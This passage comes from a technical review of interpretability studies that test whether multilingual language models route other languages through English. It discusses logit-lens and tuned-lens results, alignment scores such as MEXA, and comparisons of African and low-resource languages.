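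The percentages are probably too high. A word counts as solved if it matches any accepted answer in 35 languages at any of several layers, while the final answer must match the list for one language. That list averages 1.1 entries per word for Nepali and 2.3 for Marathi, so the test counts many correct synonyms as translation failures. The highest share in Aya-23, 82.3%, was for Spanish to Catalan. The two languages are closely related, but the Catalan list had only 1.4 answers per word. Better lists would show how much of the measured translation failure is real. Model size seems to matter less for finding the concept than for expressing it in the target language. On four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 solved about as many words as the smaller model but wrote more of them correctly, though translation still accounted for much of the failure.

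The most important result for the English-hub hypothesis is that only 48.5% of the correct answers in the earlier layers were in English in Llama-3.1, and 30.7% in Aya-23. The rest were mostly in other well-resourced languages. English was still the most common language in both models, but studies that search only for English words would have missed more than half of the correct answers. These figures may still overstate the role of English, because the instructions were always in English and the English word list was longer than most.

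The mixture of languages was similar across target languages, as one would expect if the models solved the task in a common space. But solving the task was not fully independent of the target language. Aya-23 solved 32.9 percentage points fewer words when translating from Spanish into Amharic than into English, so the target language seems to affect how well the model finds the concept, not only how well it writes the word.

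### Romanised words in the middle layers

When a model works in a language with a non-Latin script, Latin letters in the middle layers can be romanized words from that language rather than English. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2 to translate the French "porte" (door) into Hindi. Between layers 20 and 29 of 32, the lens showed pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, before the Devanagari script appeared.

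To measure how often romanised forms appear, Saji and colleagues converted each correct answer to Latin letters, looked for its pieces in the last ten layers, and counted a match whenever one piece had a probability above 0.1. Romanised forms appeared in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. They were rare at the start of a word. In Gemma-2-9b, the rate was between 0 and 1% for the first token in most languages and rose as high as 20% for the last. Saji and colleagues suggest that the model's prediction is more certain by the end of a word and so forms in an earlier layer. They give the Chinese script and the large amount of Chinese data as possible reasons for the Chinese result. Word length could also help to explain it, since Chinese words usually have few tokens, which leaves little room for the rate to rise.

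English still appeared first. In translations from French into Malayalam and Tamil, it rose in the middle layers and remained until the last few, where the target language replaced it. When the model had to write the target language in Latin letters, that language appeared one or two layers earlier than it did in its own script. *RomanLens* therefore describes romanisation as a bridge between a concept space close to English and the final script, though the low rates for first tokens suggest that romanisation plays this role only occasionally at most.

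In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found romanised forms more often when models converted words from one script to another. When Llama-2 rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", the pieces of "kaduva". The pattern held for five target scripts and for newer models, including Llama-3.1-70B. But this task depends on sound, which Latin letters represent conveniently, so the higher rate may not carry over to tasks that depend on meaning.

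A researcher who treats all Latin-script tokens as English will overstate the role of English in Hindi or Amharic, so the romanised target word needs its own curve. Short tokens such as "a" and "ka" also match by chance, and testing romanised forms of unrelated words would show how often this happens. The lens may be harder to use in newer models because Llama-3's tokenizer splits Devanagari characters into bytes, which is why Gurgurov and colleagues used the older Llama-2 for their illustrations.

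### Larger models and the language of the question

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, used the lens on whole answers in many more languages. They gave three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 multiple-choice questions, including those in Belebele's 122 language varieties. At every fourth layer, they computed the probability of the answer choices in the language of the question and in English, normalised for length, and compared them:

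log [ p(answers in the question's language) / p(answers in English) ]

A value below zero means that English is more probable than the question's language. In the smaller models, the value fell below zero in the middle layers and rose again near the end, much as the English-hub hypothesis predicts. In larger models, the question's language was often more probable even in the middle layers. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it was more probable from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models work more in separate spaces for individual languages.

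Two features of the method favour the question's language. The prompt lists the answer choices in that language, so a model can raise their probability by preparing to copy them, and larger models may be better at copying. Normalising for length can also favour fragmented languages, as in the Quechua example. Listing the choices in a third language, or leaving them out, would show whether the difference between small and large models remains.

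Lim and colleagues also found that languages with a stronger preference for their own words tended to have lower accuracy. On a commonsense test in ten languages, the correlation was −0.9 in all three Qwen models. On Belebele, the correlation between this preference and how consistently a language's answers matched those in other languages was weaker, falling from −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model to zero in the largest. These correlations don't show that leaving an English-centred space causes errors, because a model that knows a language poorly may both answer badly in it and fail to connect it to other languages. Yoruba may be an example, because when they plotted the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B directly, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38, but low-resource languages such as Yoruba stayed apart.

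### Three probes, different answers

The most serious objection to the logit lens comes from Bayazit and colleagues, who applied several probes to the same hidden states. One set of tests used questions in ten non-English languages from INCLUDE, a benchmark of regional knowledge. The logit lens gave much more weight to English than a tuned lens and a geometric probe did, and both of these favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the geometric probe was widest between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers, especially in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1.

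The logit lens favours English partly because English has so many whole-word tokens. The lens also reads a middle-layer state as if it were a final one. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues showed that this can misread earlier states, because models represent the same information differently at different depths. They also found that the lens consistently gives some tokens too much probability. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues did not sort the overrated tokens by language, but if many of them are English, English will appear whatever the prompt.

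The tuned lens corrects for these differences by adjusting each hidden state before decoding it:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Researchers train the tuned lens's matrix *A* and vector *b* separately for each layer so that its output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens better at predicting what the model will write, but it can hide the use of English in the middle layers. Suppose a middle-layer state represents a flower, lies closest to the English word, and also carries a signal that the answer must be in French. The final prediction is "fleur", so training teaches the tuned lens to raise the scores of French tokens whenever that signal is present. It will then show French at a layer where the ordinary lens shows English. Wendler et al. and Saji et al. avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

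A tuned lens also needs training text. Bayazit and colleagues trained theirs on equal amounts of web text in 27 languages. A lens trained without Quechua text might never learn which signal goes with Quechua tokens, so its results for Quechua would be hard to interpret.

The geometric probe assigns each hidden state to a language without decoding it into words. At each layer, Bayazit and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states that text in each language produces, then calculated which language's distribution a new state most probably came from. This probe favours the input language because it relies on whatever distinguishes one language's text from another's, and that difference can be small compared with what the languages share. Suppose French and English states differ by 3 units in one direction, and vary by only 0.5 units in that direction within each language.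 The probe will almost never confuse them, even if translations are nearly identical in thousands of other directions. It may also treat differences in script or tokenization as differences in language.

The disagreement persists through training. Bayazit and colleagues compared the geometric probe and the ordinary lens at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Apertus, and the two seldom gave the same leading language. In OLMo-2, the geometric probe separated the languages clearly from the first checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, while the lens's results took another 20% to 30% of training to settle. A study that uses checkpoints to find when a hub forms could therefore get different answers from different probes.

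### Why no probe can settle the question

To decide which probe is right, researchers would need a model whose internal language they already knew, and none is available. Developers know what text they trained a model on, but not which language, if any, its middle layers use. A probe's accuracy at predicting the model's output does not help either, since a model could write perfect French after passing through English. Bayazit and colleagues accept that their comparison documents the disagreement without resolving it.

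The probes may measure different things. The logit lens estimates which word would come out if the model stopped at that layer. The tuned lens estimates which word will come out at the end, and the geometric probe estimates which language's text produces similar states. A French prompt could produce a state that decodes most easily as "flower", leads to the output "fleur", and still resembles the states produced by other French text. All three probes would then be correct, and there would be no single answer to which language the model is using. Only changing the hidden states can show whether the model depends on the part that decodes as English.

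### What the lens can still show

The lens is more reliable for comparisons than for absolute levels. Its bias towards English may be similar in two languages with similar tokenization, so a difference between Danish and Finnish is better evidence than the height of either curve. Comparisons between models are riskier because the bias can change with each model's vocabulary. Even so, the fall in the English signal from Llama-2 to Apertus is informative if single-token answers also show it.

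The lens can also show that a model has understood a prompt. If the answer should be "yachay wasi" and "school" stands out from unrelated English words in the middle layers, the model has probably extracted the meaning, whether or not it works in English. This is useful for languages that a model reads better than it writes. The absence of "school" is weaker evidence that the model has not understood, because the lens may fail to decode the model's internal state. In BLOOM and a small model called OPT, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

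Each probe has a known bias, so a result that goes against the bias is stronger evidence than one that agrees with it. The logit lens favours English, so finding English there for Quechua input is weak evidence of an English centre, while finding Spanish would be fairly strong evidence against one. The geometric probe favours the input language. In that probe, Aya-23's states moved towards English for a stretch of layers before moving back, which is better evidence of English influence than a high English curve in the logit lens would be. Apertus's states moved almost entirely towards languages other than English. The geometric probe is also practical for low-resource languages, since Bayazit and colleagues needed no more than 100 prompts per language to fit it.

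## Measuring how closely sentences match their English translations

Researchers can test the entry claim, that sentences in a language enter the shared space, by comparing the hidden states of parallel sentences. Unlike the logit lens, this method does not rely on the model's vocabulary. A model's cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which its hidden states are more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences.

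### Why raw cosine similarity misleads

Sakajo and colleagues compared how Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B represent English sentences and their translations into seven languages. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity was close to 0.9 for every language, including Jinghpaw, a Sino-Tibetan language of northern Myanmar. Yet Gemma could barely translate Jinghpaw into English, scoring 1.2 on BLEU, compared with 35.4 for German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

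The cause is the crowding of hidden states described earlier, known as anisotropy. Suppose that each state is the sum of a part *m*, common to all sentences, and a part *d*, specific to the sentence and orthogonal to *m*. For unrelated sentences, whose specific parts are orthogonal to each other and equally long,

cos = |m|² / (|m|² + |d|²)

If the part shared by all sentence vectors, *m*, is three times as long as the part specific to each sentence, *d*, unrelated sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.90. Translations whose specific parts have a cosine similarity of 0.5 reach only 0.95.

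The common part also differs in size between languages. For each of 116 languages, Kargaran and colleagues averaged the similarity of English sentences to their translations and, separately, to unrelated sentences in that language. Across languages, the two averages correlated at 0.92 in Gemma 1 and 0.91 in Llama 1, so a language with a high score for translations usually had a high score for unrelated sentences too.

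Similarity can change substantially with little change in ability. Meyer and Buys further trained models on African languages, and in some runs they penalised the model for giving different tokens similar states. In those runs, average similarity in the final layer fell by 0.18 to 0.69, depending on the model, but the larger models performed only marginally better than after ordinary further training.

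### The MEXA score

Kargaran and colleagues' score, MEXA, uses rankings instead of absolute values. For *n* parallel sentences at one layer, let cᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between sentence *i* in the tested language and sentence *j* in English. Then

MEXA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A pair counts only if each sentence is the other's closest match.

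The method represents each sentence as a single vector, a weighted average of its tokens' states. The weights rise with position because later tokens carry more of the context. In a sentence of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Here is an example with three sentences. **All numbers in it are invented.**

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua 1 | **0.93** | 0.90 | 0.91 |
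| Quechua 2 | 0.89 | **0.92** | 0.94 |
| Quechua 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | **0.95** |

The first pair counts, because 0.93 is the highest value in its row and its column. The second does not, because Quechua 2 is closer to English 3 (0.94) than to its own translation (0.92). The third pair counts, so MEXA is 2/3, although all three translations have a similarity above 0.9. A language whose translations scored only 0.5 would have a MEXA of 1 if every unrelated pair scored 0.2.

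If the similarities were random, each of these pairs would have a one in five chance of counting, because the bold value would have to be the largest of five. With 100 sentences, the chance falls to 1 in 199, and Kargaran and colleagues put the probability of reaching a score of 0.05 by luck at 0.00016. The test gets harder as sentences are added, so scores are comparable only between studies that use the same number of sentences. A sample of 100 sentences is also too small to separate languages with similar scores, since a score of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.60.

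Each layer of a model has its own score. The average across layers predicted task performance slightly better overall than the highest layer score did. However, the highest score is more relevant to whether a language enters the shared space, because the language may be in that space in only some layers.

### Nine models from 2023 and 2024

Kargaran and colleagues applied MEXA to nine models, using 100 FLORES-200 sentences in each of 204 combinations of language and script, and 103 Bible verses in each of 1,401. They compared the scores with accuracy on Belebele's reading questions and on machine-translated versions of two English benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and ARC (school science). The average correlation was 0.90, with 0.93 for FLORES and 0.88 for the Bible. On Belebele, MEXA correlated with accuracy much more strongly than raw cosine similarity did (0.93 against 0.77 in Gemma 1,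 and 0.84 against 0.65 in Llama 1).

This check covers fewer languages than the score does. Belebele shares only about 100 languages with the Bible collection, and the other two benchmarks cover just over 30 languages each. For roughly 1,300 of the Bible's language–script combinations, the study has no task scores to confirm that MEXA measures anything useful.

The table gives averages over 116 languages for FLORES and 101 for the Bible, using the best layer for each language. Random guessing on Belebele would give an accuracy of 0.25.

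| Model | MEXA, FLORES | MEXA, Bible | Belebele in English | Belebele in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Alignment nearly doubled between Llama 1 and Llama 3.1. The Llama 2 figure matters most for the English-hub hypothesis, because much of the original evidence came from that family. On average, the smallest Llama 2 model matched only a quarter of FLORES sentences with their English translations, and outside English it answered Belebele questions barely better than chance. Researchers saw French and Chinese being processed through English, but the same therefore can't be assumed for most of the other languages, in which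 this model showed little comprehension.

Kargaran and colleagues also plotted representations of sentences in 20 language–script combinations from three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 13, most languages mixed, but the very low-resource ones with the lowest scores stayed in separate clusters. The plot used t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can exaggerate gaps between groups. It therefore suggests that these languages may have a separate region, but doesn't establish that they do.

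### Scarce text and unfamiliar scripts

The study's scores for individual languages allow the matched-pair comparison proposed earlier. Each published score is the best-layer MEXA multiplied by the model's English accuracy on Belebele. English averages 0.77 across the nine models.

| Better-resourced language | Score | Relative with less text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.69 | Minangkabau | 0.44 |
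| Turkish | 0.55 | Turkmen | 0.28 |
| Hindi | 0.53 | Bhojpuri | 0.40 |
| Icelandic | 0.51 | Faroese | 0.48 |
| Zulu | 0.21 | Swati | 0.16 |
| Amharic | 0.11 | Tigrinya | 0.03 |

All six pairs differ in the same direction, which would happen only 3% of the time if the amount of text had no effect. But scores depend on more than the amount of text in the language itself. Faroese and Yoruba have similar amounts in MADLAD-400, yet Faroese scores 0.48 and Yoruba 0.11, probably because Faroese has better-resourced relatives.

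Scores also depend on script. In FLORES, Minangkabau scores 0.44 in Latin script and 0.03 in Arabic script, while Standard Arabic scores 0.60 in Arabic script and 0.18 in Latin script. Because each comparison involves a single language, the likely causes are tokenization and a lack of text in the rarer script.

Comparing different models on the same language, Amharic, gives similar evidence. After dividing out English accuracy, Amharic's MEXA score is about 0.52 in Gemma 2 and 0.05 in Llama 3.1 8B. Since Gemma 2 aligns Amharic with English much more closely, the difference between the two languages can't by itself explain why Amharic stays out of the shared space in Llama.

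### The same measurement on newer models

In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral's Ministral 3 14B, each in a base version and one trained to follow instructions. They computed alignment in 27 ways, including rankings much like MEXA's, for 44 languages using 997 FLORES sentences. The best correlations between alignment with English and Belebele accuracy were 0.92 and 0.95 for the two Qwen models, 0.97 and 0.96 for Ministral, and 0.70 and 0.85 for Gemma.

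Alignment with English therefore still predicts performance, though these figures overstate the relationship because each is the best of 27 attempts and Belebele's passages come from FLORES. Gemma's weaker result may reflect progress, because a model that handles nearly every language well leaves less variation to predict. Gemma had the highest translation scores for every target language. Its base version scored 24.5 for translation into Amharic on chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences, while Qwen3 scored 7.9 and Ministral 4.6. The gap between model families that appeared in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 persists in this generation.

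### Japanese and Korean in Llama-3

A language's hidden states can align well with those of English and still occupy a separate region. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* gave LLaMA3-8B the same 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean, and plotted the hidden state of each question's last token along the two directions in which the states varied most. The languages formed separate groups in the first layers, moved closer together in the middle layers and separated again in the last ones. Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others. Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B showed similar patterns. Japanese and Korean both have plenty of text, so scarcity is an unlikely reason for their separation. Grammar and script are more likely reasons, but a comparison of only five languages can't show which is responsible.

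Kargaran and colleagues, however, found a MEXA of about 0.96 for Korean in the same Llama model. The two findings are compatible. Suppose every Korean state equals the English state for the same sentence plus a fixed vector *v*. The Korean sentences would then form their own cluster, but the closest English sentence to each would usually still be its translation, so the offset would have little effect on MEXA.

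*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter criterion than MEXA, requiring a sentence and its translation to be more similar than different sentences within the same language. If a language passes MEXA but fails this criterion, its sentences are arranged like their English translations but do not occupy the same region. Reporting both scores would show how fully the language has entered the shared space.

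*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* also tested whether the move towards the shared space matters for answering questions. The researchers looked for neurons (individual units inside a layer) whose output brings a state closer to the midpoint between the average English state and the average state in the other language. They then switched off the 1,000 most effective neurons, about 0.2% of the total, and scored the model's answers by word overlap with the correct answer (F1). The table covers questions that the model answered reasonably well before the neurons were switched off.

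| Language | F1 before | Change, selected neurons off | Change, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The small losses for Japanese and Korean suggest that the model relies less on the shared space in these languages. But their representations have further to move, so the model may use more than 1,000 neurons to move them, and switching off a fixed number would then do less damage. The experiment also cannot show that English is the centre, because the researchers assumed this when they defined the midpoint.

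### A structural difference that may come from the tokenizer

Sakajo and colleagues found differences between languages that don't show up in average similarity. They took 997 sentences in eight languages and, at each layer, built a tree for each sentence by linking the tokens with the closest hidden states. They counted how many tokens they had to insert or delete to turn the English sentence's tree into its translation's tree, and divided by the number of tokens in the longer sentence. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the trees for German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian were fairly close to the English ones. The distance was greater for three low-resource languages, increasing from Aranese (a variety of Occitan spoken in Spain) to Guarani to Jinghpaw. In Olmo 3 7B, which was trained mainly on English, all the languages were about equally distant from English.

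The paper attributes the two groups to the training data, but sentence length alone could produce them. A tree of 27 tokens cannot become one of 55 without at least 28 insertions, so the distance can never be less than

1 − (tokens in the shorter sentence / tokens in the longer one)

Applying this to the average lengths that Sakajo and colleagues report gives approximate minimum distances from English:

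| Language | Gemma 3 4B: tokens | Minimum distance | Olmo 3 7B: tokens | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | – | 26 | – |
| Chinese | 29 | 0.08 | 49 | 0.47 |
| Indonesian | 31 | 0.12 | 40 | 0.36 |
| Japanese | 32 | 0.17 | 59 | 0.56 |
| German | 35 | 0.23 | 41 | 0.36 |
| Aranese | 46 | 0.41 | 49 | 0.47 |
| Guarani | 51 | 0.47 | 56 | 0.54 |
| Jinghpaw | 55 | 0.51 | 60 | 0.57 |

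In Gemma, the minimum distances already fall into the same two groups, and the three low-resource languages are in the same order as in the paper. In Olmo, whose tokenizer also fragments Chinese and Japanese, the groups overlap. The structural difference may therefore reflect how the tokenizer splits a language more than how the model represents it. Comparing only translations that have the same number of tokens as the English sentence would help settle this.

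Gemma and Qwen would also fail a competence check in two of the three low-resource languages. When translating into English, they had BLEU scores of 3.9 and 5.4 respectively for Guarani, and 1.2 and 3.6 for Jinghpaw. Aranese is more informative because Qwen scored 19.5, not far below its 22.3 for Japanese.

### What high and low alignment can show

A high score shows that a language shares a space with English, but not that English is at the centre of that space. *From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) computed a score like MEXA from neuron activity in Llama 3.1 8B, and reported 0.73 between English and German but 0.84 between Italian and French. German could match English equally well in a neutral space or one centred on French.

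Models can represent translations similarly even when they are trained separately. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had each learned a single language from separate text. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two models arrange the same sentences in similar patterns, even if one pattern is rotated relative to the other. Over 36 language pairs, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled. The English model also aligned with the Swahili, Tagalog, Uzbek and Amharic models. The non-English models had seen almost no English, so they cannot have worked through it. A high CKA within one multilingual model is therefore weak evidence of a shared space. This objection applies less to MEXA, which does not allow for rotation.

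The same experiment gives some of the cleanest evidence on typological distance, because all the models in the main comparison were trained on equivalent amounts of text. Alignment was 0.82 between English and German but 0.64 between Chinese and Arabic, and it fell as syntactic distance rose (a correlation of −0.64). It also rose as the amount of training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Both distance and the amount of text therefore seem to affect alignment, although the 36 pairs come from only nine languages and are far from independent.

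Low scores are harder to interpret because the model may not know the language, the tokenizer may fragment its words, or the translations may be poor. The choice of sentences can also matter as much as the choice of language. Huang and colleagues used ordinary hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B to match sentences with their English translations. On FLORES, they matched 84% of sentences in well-resourced languages and 41% in the rest. On Tatoeba, a collection of sentences written by volunteers, they matched 17% and 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that Tatoeba contains many near-duplicates, which are easy to confuse. When they used neuron activity instead of hidden states, the Tatoeba figures rose to 58% and 32%, but the FLORES figures barely changed. A low score is evidence of a separate region only if the model passes a competence check on the same sentences, a speaker has approved the translations,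 and the score stays low with another representation.

### Whether the correlation supports the hypothesis

The correlation between MEXA and task scores largely presupposes the English-hub hypothesis. Kargaran and colleagues built the score on the assumption that models use English as a pivot, so they compared every language only with English. A model that has seen more Swahili will answer Swahili questions better and represent Swahili sentences more accurately. More accurate representations should be closer to those of the sentences' translations in any language the model knows well, so the correlation would appear with or without an English centre.

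Other results suggest that English is not essential to the prediction. Al Ali and colleagues found that, in Qwen3, a language's alignment with English correlated with its average alignment with the other languages. The correlation ranged from 0.55 to above 0.99 depending on the method, and was above 0.8 for most methods. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that alignment between any two languages is a better predictor than linguistic similarity of how well examples in one language help a model perform a task in the other.

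Al Ali and colleagues' translation experiment is a more demanding test because it compares alignment with English against alignment with another language. In five of the six models, the quality of translation between two non-English languages correlated more strongly with the source's alignment with English than with its alignment with the target (0.82 against 0.59 in the base version of Qwen3). When the researchers combined source–English, English–target and source–target alignment to predict translation quality, the best weight for source–target alignment was zero or close to it across all pairs, but at least 84% for seven pairs of mutually intelligible languages.

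They interpret this as new evidence that models use English as a pivot, though they may not do so when the languages are close. But the two English scores also reflect how well the model handles the source and target languages, and translation depends on both. French might work just as well as the reference language, but the experiment did not test this.

Ravisankar and colleagues removed a different confound by comparing questions within each language. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, its instruction-tuned version and Aya-23-8B in up to 24 languages, using only questions that the model answered correctly in English. In the middle layers, questions that the model also answered correctly in the other language were more closely aligned with their English versions than questions it got wrong. Differences between languages in data or script cannot explain this, but an unfamiliar word could, because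 it would both make the question's representation less similar to that of its translation and lead to a wrong answer.

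## Checking whether English is the centre or only one neighbour

Most studies compare each language only with English, so they can't show whether the shared space has a different centre. Swahili sentences that lie close to their English translations may lie closer still to their Zulu ones. With 12 languages, comparing each with English covers 11 of the 66 possible pairs, and only the other 55 could reveal a different centre. The MEXA score compares languages only with English, and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* adopts English as the core of the shared space from the start. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that similarity between English and other languages peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers of Llama-2 and BLOOM, and took this as a sign of a shared concept space. Its main text shows only pairs that include English, "for clarity", and leaves the rest to an appendix.

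### Comparing every pair

The full comparison needs parallel sentences in the tested languages, in English and in the other candidate centres. It has four steps:

1. For each pair of languages, compute the average similarity of translations at a given layer, and subtract the average similarity of mismatched sentences.
2. For each candidate centre, average these values over all the other languages. Also record each language's nearest neighbour.
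3. Subtract each language's mean vector from all its sentences and repeat steps 1 and 2.
4. Repeat the whole comparison with one language family left out, then one region. A real centre should keep its lead.

The third step removes whatever all sentences in a language have in common. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on multilingual search, describes the same procedure as a standard way to reduce language bias. Write each hidden state as h = μ + d, where μ is the language's mean and d is the part specific to the sentence. For languages a and b, the average squared distance between translations is then

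|μₐ − μ_b|² + average of |dₐ − d_b|²

The first term measures how far apart the two languages lie, and the second measures how differently they arrange the same meanings. Subtracting each language's mean removes the first term. If English is closest to the other languages only before the subtraction, they lie around it but do not arrange meanings the way English does.

The first term can matter even when models match translations well. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often an English item's closest item in another language was its correct match. Subtracting the means raised the rate from about 0.97 to 0.9998 in one model and from 0.96 to 0.9997 in another. The researchers estimated the means from 2,085 items and tested on 2,061 others, so the gain did not come from using the same items twice.

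Step 4 is necessary because the choice of languages affects which one comes out as the centre. Let m be the average of all the languages' mean vectors. Then the average squared distance from candidate c to all the languages is

|μ_c − m|² + V

where V is the same for every candidate. The winner is the language nearest to m, and a sample made up mostly of European languages pulls m towards Europe. Some language always wins, even in a neutral space, so the size of the lead matters too.

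### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests three East African languages: Kinyarwanda, Luganda and Kikuyu. The first comparison adds English and French, and the second also adds Swahili, which many people in the region use as a common language. The table gives the similarities after subtracting the means. **All numbers in this example are invented.**

| | English | French | Kinyarwanda | Luganda | Kikuyu | Swahili |
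|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| French | 0.80 | – | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.52 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Luganda | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.48 | – | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Kikuyu | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | – | 0.72 |
| **Average without Swahili** | **0.58** | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | – |
| **Average with Swahili** | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | **0.65** |

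Without Swahili, English has the highest average similarity and is the nearest neighbour of all four other languages. With Swahili included, the three tested languages are closest to Swahili, and only French is still closest to English. But adding three more European languages with the same similarities as French would give English the highest average again, by 0.66 to 0.61. The nearest neighbours of the tested languages would not change, so they are a better guide than the overall average.

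The first five languages already contained a warning. If two languages have nothing in common except what each shares with English, their similarity should be about the product of their similarities to English:

sim(a, b) ≈ sim(a, English) × sim(b, English)

For Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, the product is 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.25, but the measured value is 0.44. The two languages therefore share something that English does not account for. This check works even when researchers have not thought of the right regional language.

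### Nine African languages in Gemma 4

Said and Shock (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, using Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 60 layers. They chose nine African languages and three controls: Danish, Finnish and Quechua. Their 1,628 English sentences combined 37 templates with the names of 44 cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half of them African and half Western. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, translated the sentences.

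They first measured each language against English. A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from hidden states. Said and Shock trained one on English sentences to tell the four types of entity apart, then applied it to the other languages, using entities that were not in the training data. They also computed a direction for each language that separates sentences about Africa from sentences about the West:

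v = (mean of African sentences − mean of Western sentences), scaled to length 1

Whatever all sentences in a language have in common cancels out in this subtraction. The angle between a language's direction and the English one shows how similarly the model represents the contrast. A third measure, Procrustes similarity, subtracts the means and rotates one language's vectors to fit the English ones as closely as possible. The results at layer 19 were:

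| Language | Probe accuracy | Angle with English | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 71% | 26° | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 61% | 75° | 0.77 |
| Finnish | 55% | 42° | 0.69 |
| Amharic | 54% | 54° | 0.75 |
| Quechua | 51% | 51° | 0.50 |
| Somali | 49% | 72° | 0.67 |
| Hausa | 44% | 69° | 0.68 |
| Zulu | 40% | 84° | 0.63 |
| Wolof | 38% | 50° | 0.58 |
| Songhai | 38% | 52° | 0.56 |
| Igbo | 33% | 69° | 0.63 |
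| Yoruba | 26% | 76° | 0.60 |

Guessing would give 25%, so the English probe is useless for Yoruba. The model may still encode what the sentence is about, but along different directions from the English ones. Yoruba scores above Quechua on Procrustes similarity, which allows for rotation, but far below it on the probe. A fourth measure, SVCCA, which compares the most strongly correlated components, hardly separates the languages (0.62 to 0.69). By the last layer, layer 59, probe accuracy had fallen to between 26% and 32% for every language.

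Said and Shock then compared the Africa–West directions of every African language with those of the other African languages and the controls. Five of the nine languages belong to the Niger–Congo family (Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu and Wolof) and three to Afro-Asiatic (Hausa, Amharic and Somali). The average cosines were:

| Layer | Among all nine | All nine and controls | Within Niger–Congo | Niger–Congo and Afro-Asiatic | Niger–Congo and controls |
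|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| 14 | 0.815 | 0.540 | 0.813 | 0.819 | 0.512 |
| 19 | 0.746 | 0.345 | 0.757 | 0.767 | 0.280 |
| 24 | 0.596 | 0.282 | 0.613 | 0.630 | 0.211 |
| 34 | 0.453 | 0.401 | 0.488 | 0.445 | 0.386 |
| 59 | 0.821 | 0.742 | 0.911 | 0.779 | 0.799 |

At layer 19, the African languages are much more similar to one another (0.746) than to the controls (0.345). English is only slightly closer to them than the controls are, with an average cosine of about 0.39 from the angles in the previous table. If the African languages shared only what each shares with English, the product rule would predict an average of about 0.29 with the controls, which is close to the measured value, and about 0.15 among themselves, which is far too low. For this contrast, English could account for most of what the African languages share with Danish, Finnish and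 Quechua, but not for what they share with one another.

Said and Shock compared two related Nigerian languages, Yoruba and Igbo, with Hausa, a Nigerian language unrelated to either. Yoruba and Igbo were more similar to each other than to Hausa at 11 of the 12 layers measured, by 0.116 on average. At layer 19 the difference was about 0.08, a fifth of the gap between the African languages and the controls. The comparison controls for country but not for region, since Yoruba and Igbo are both southern languages and Hausa is mainly northern.

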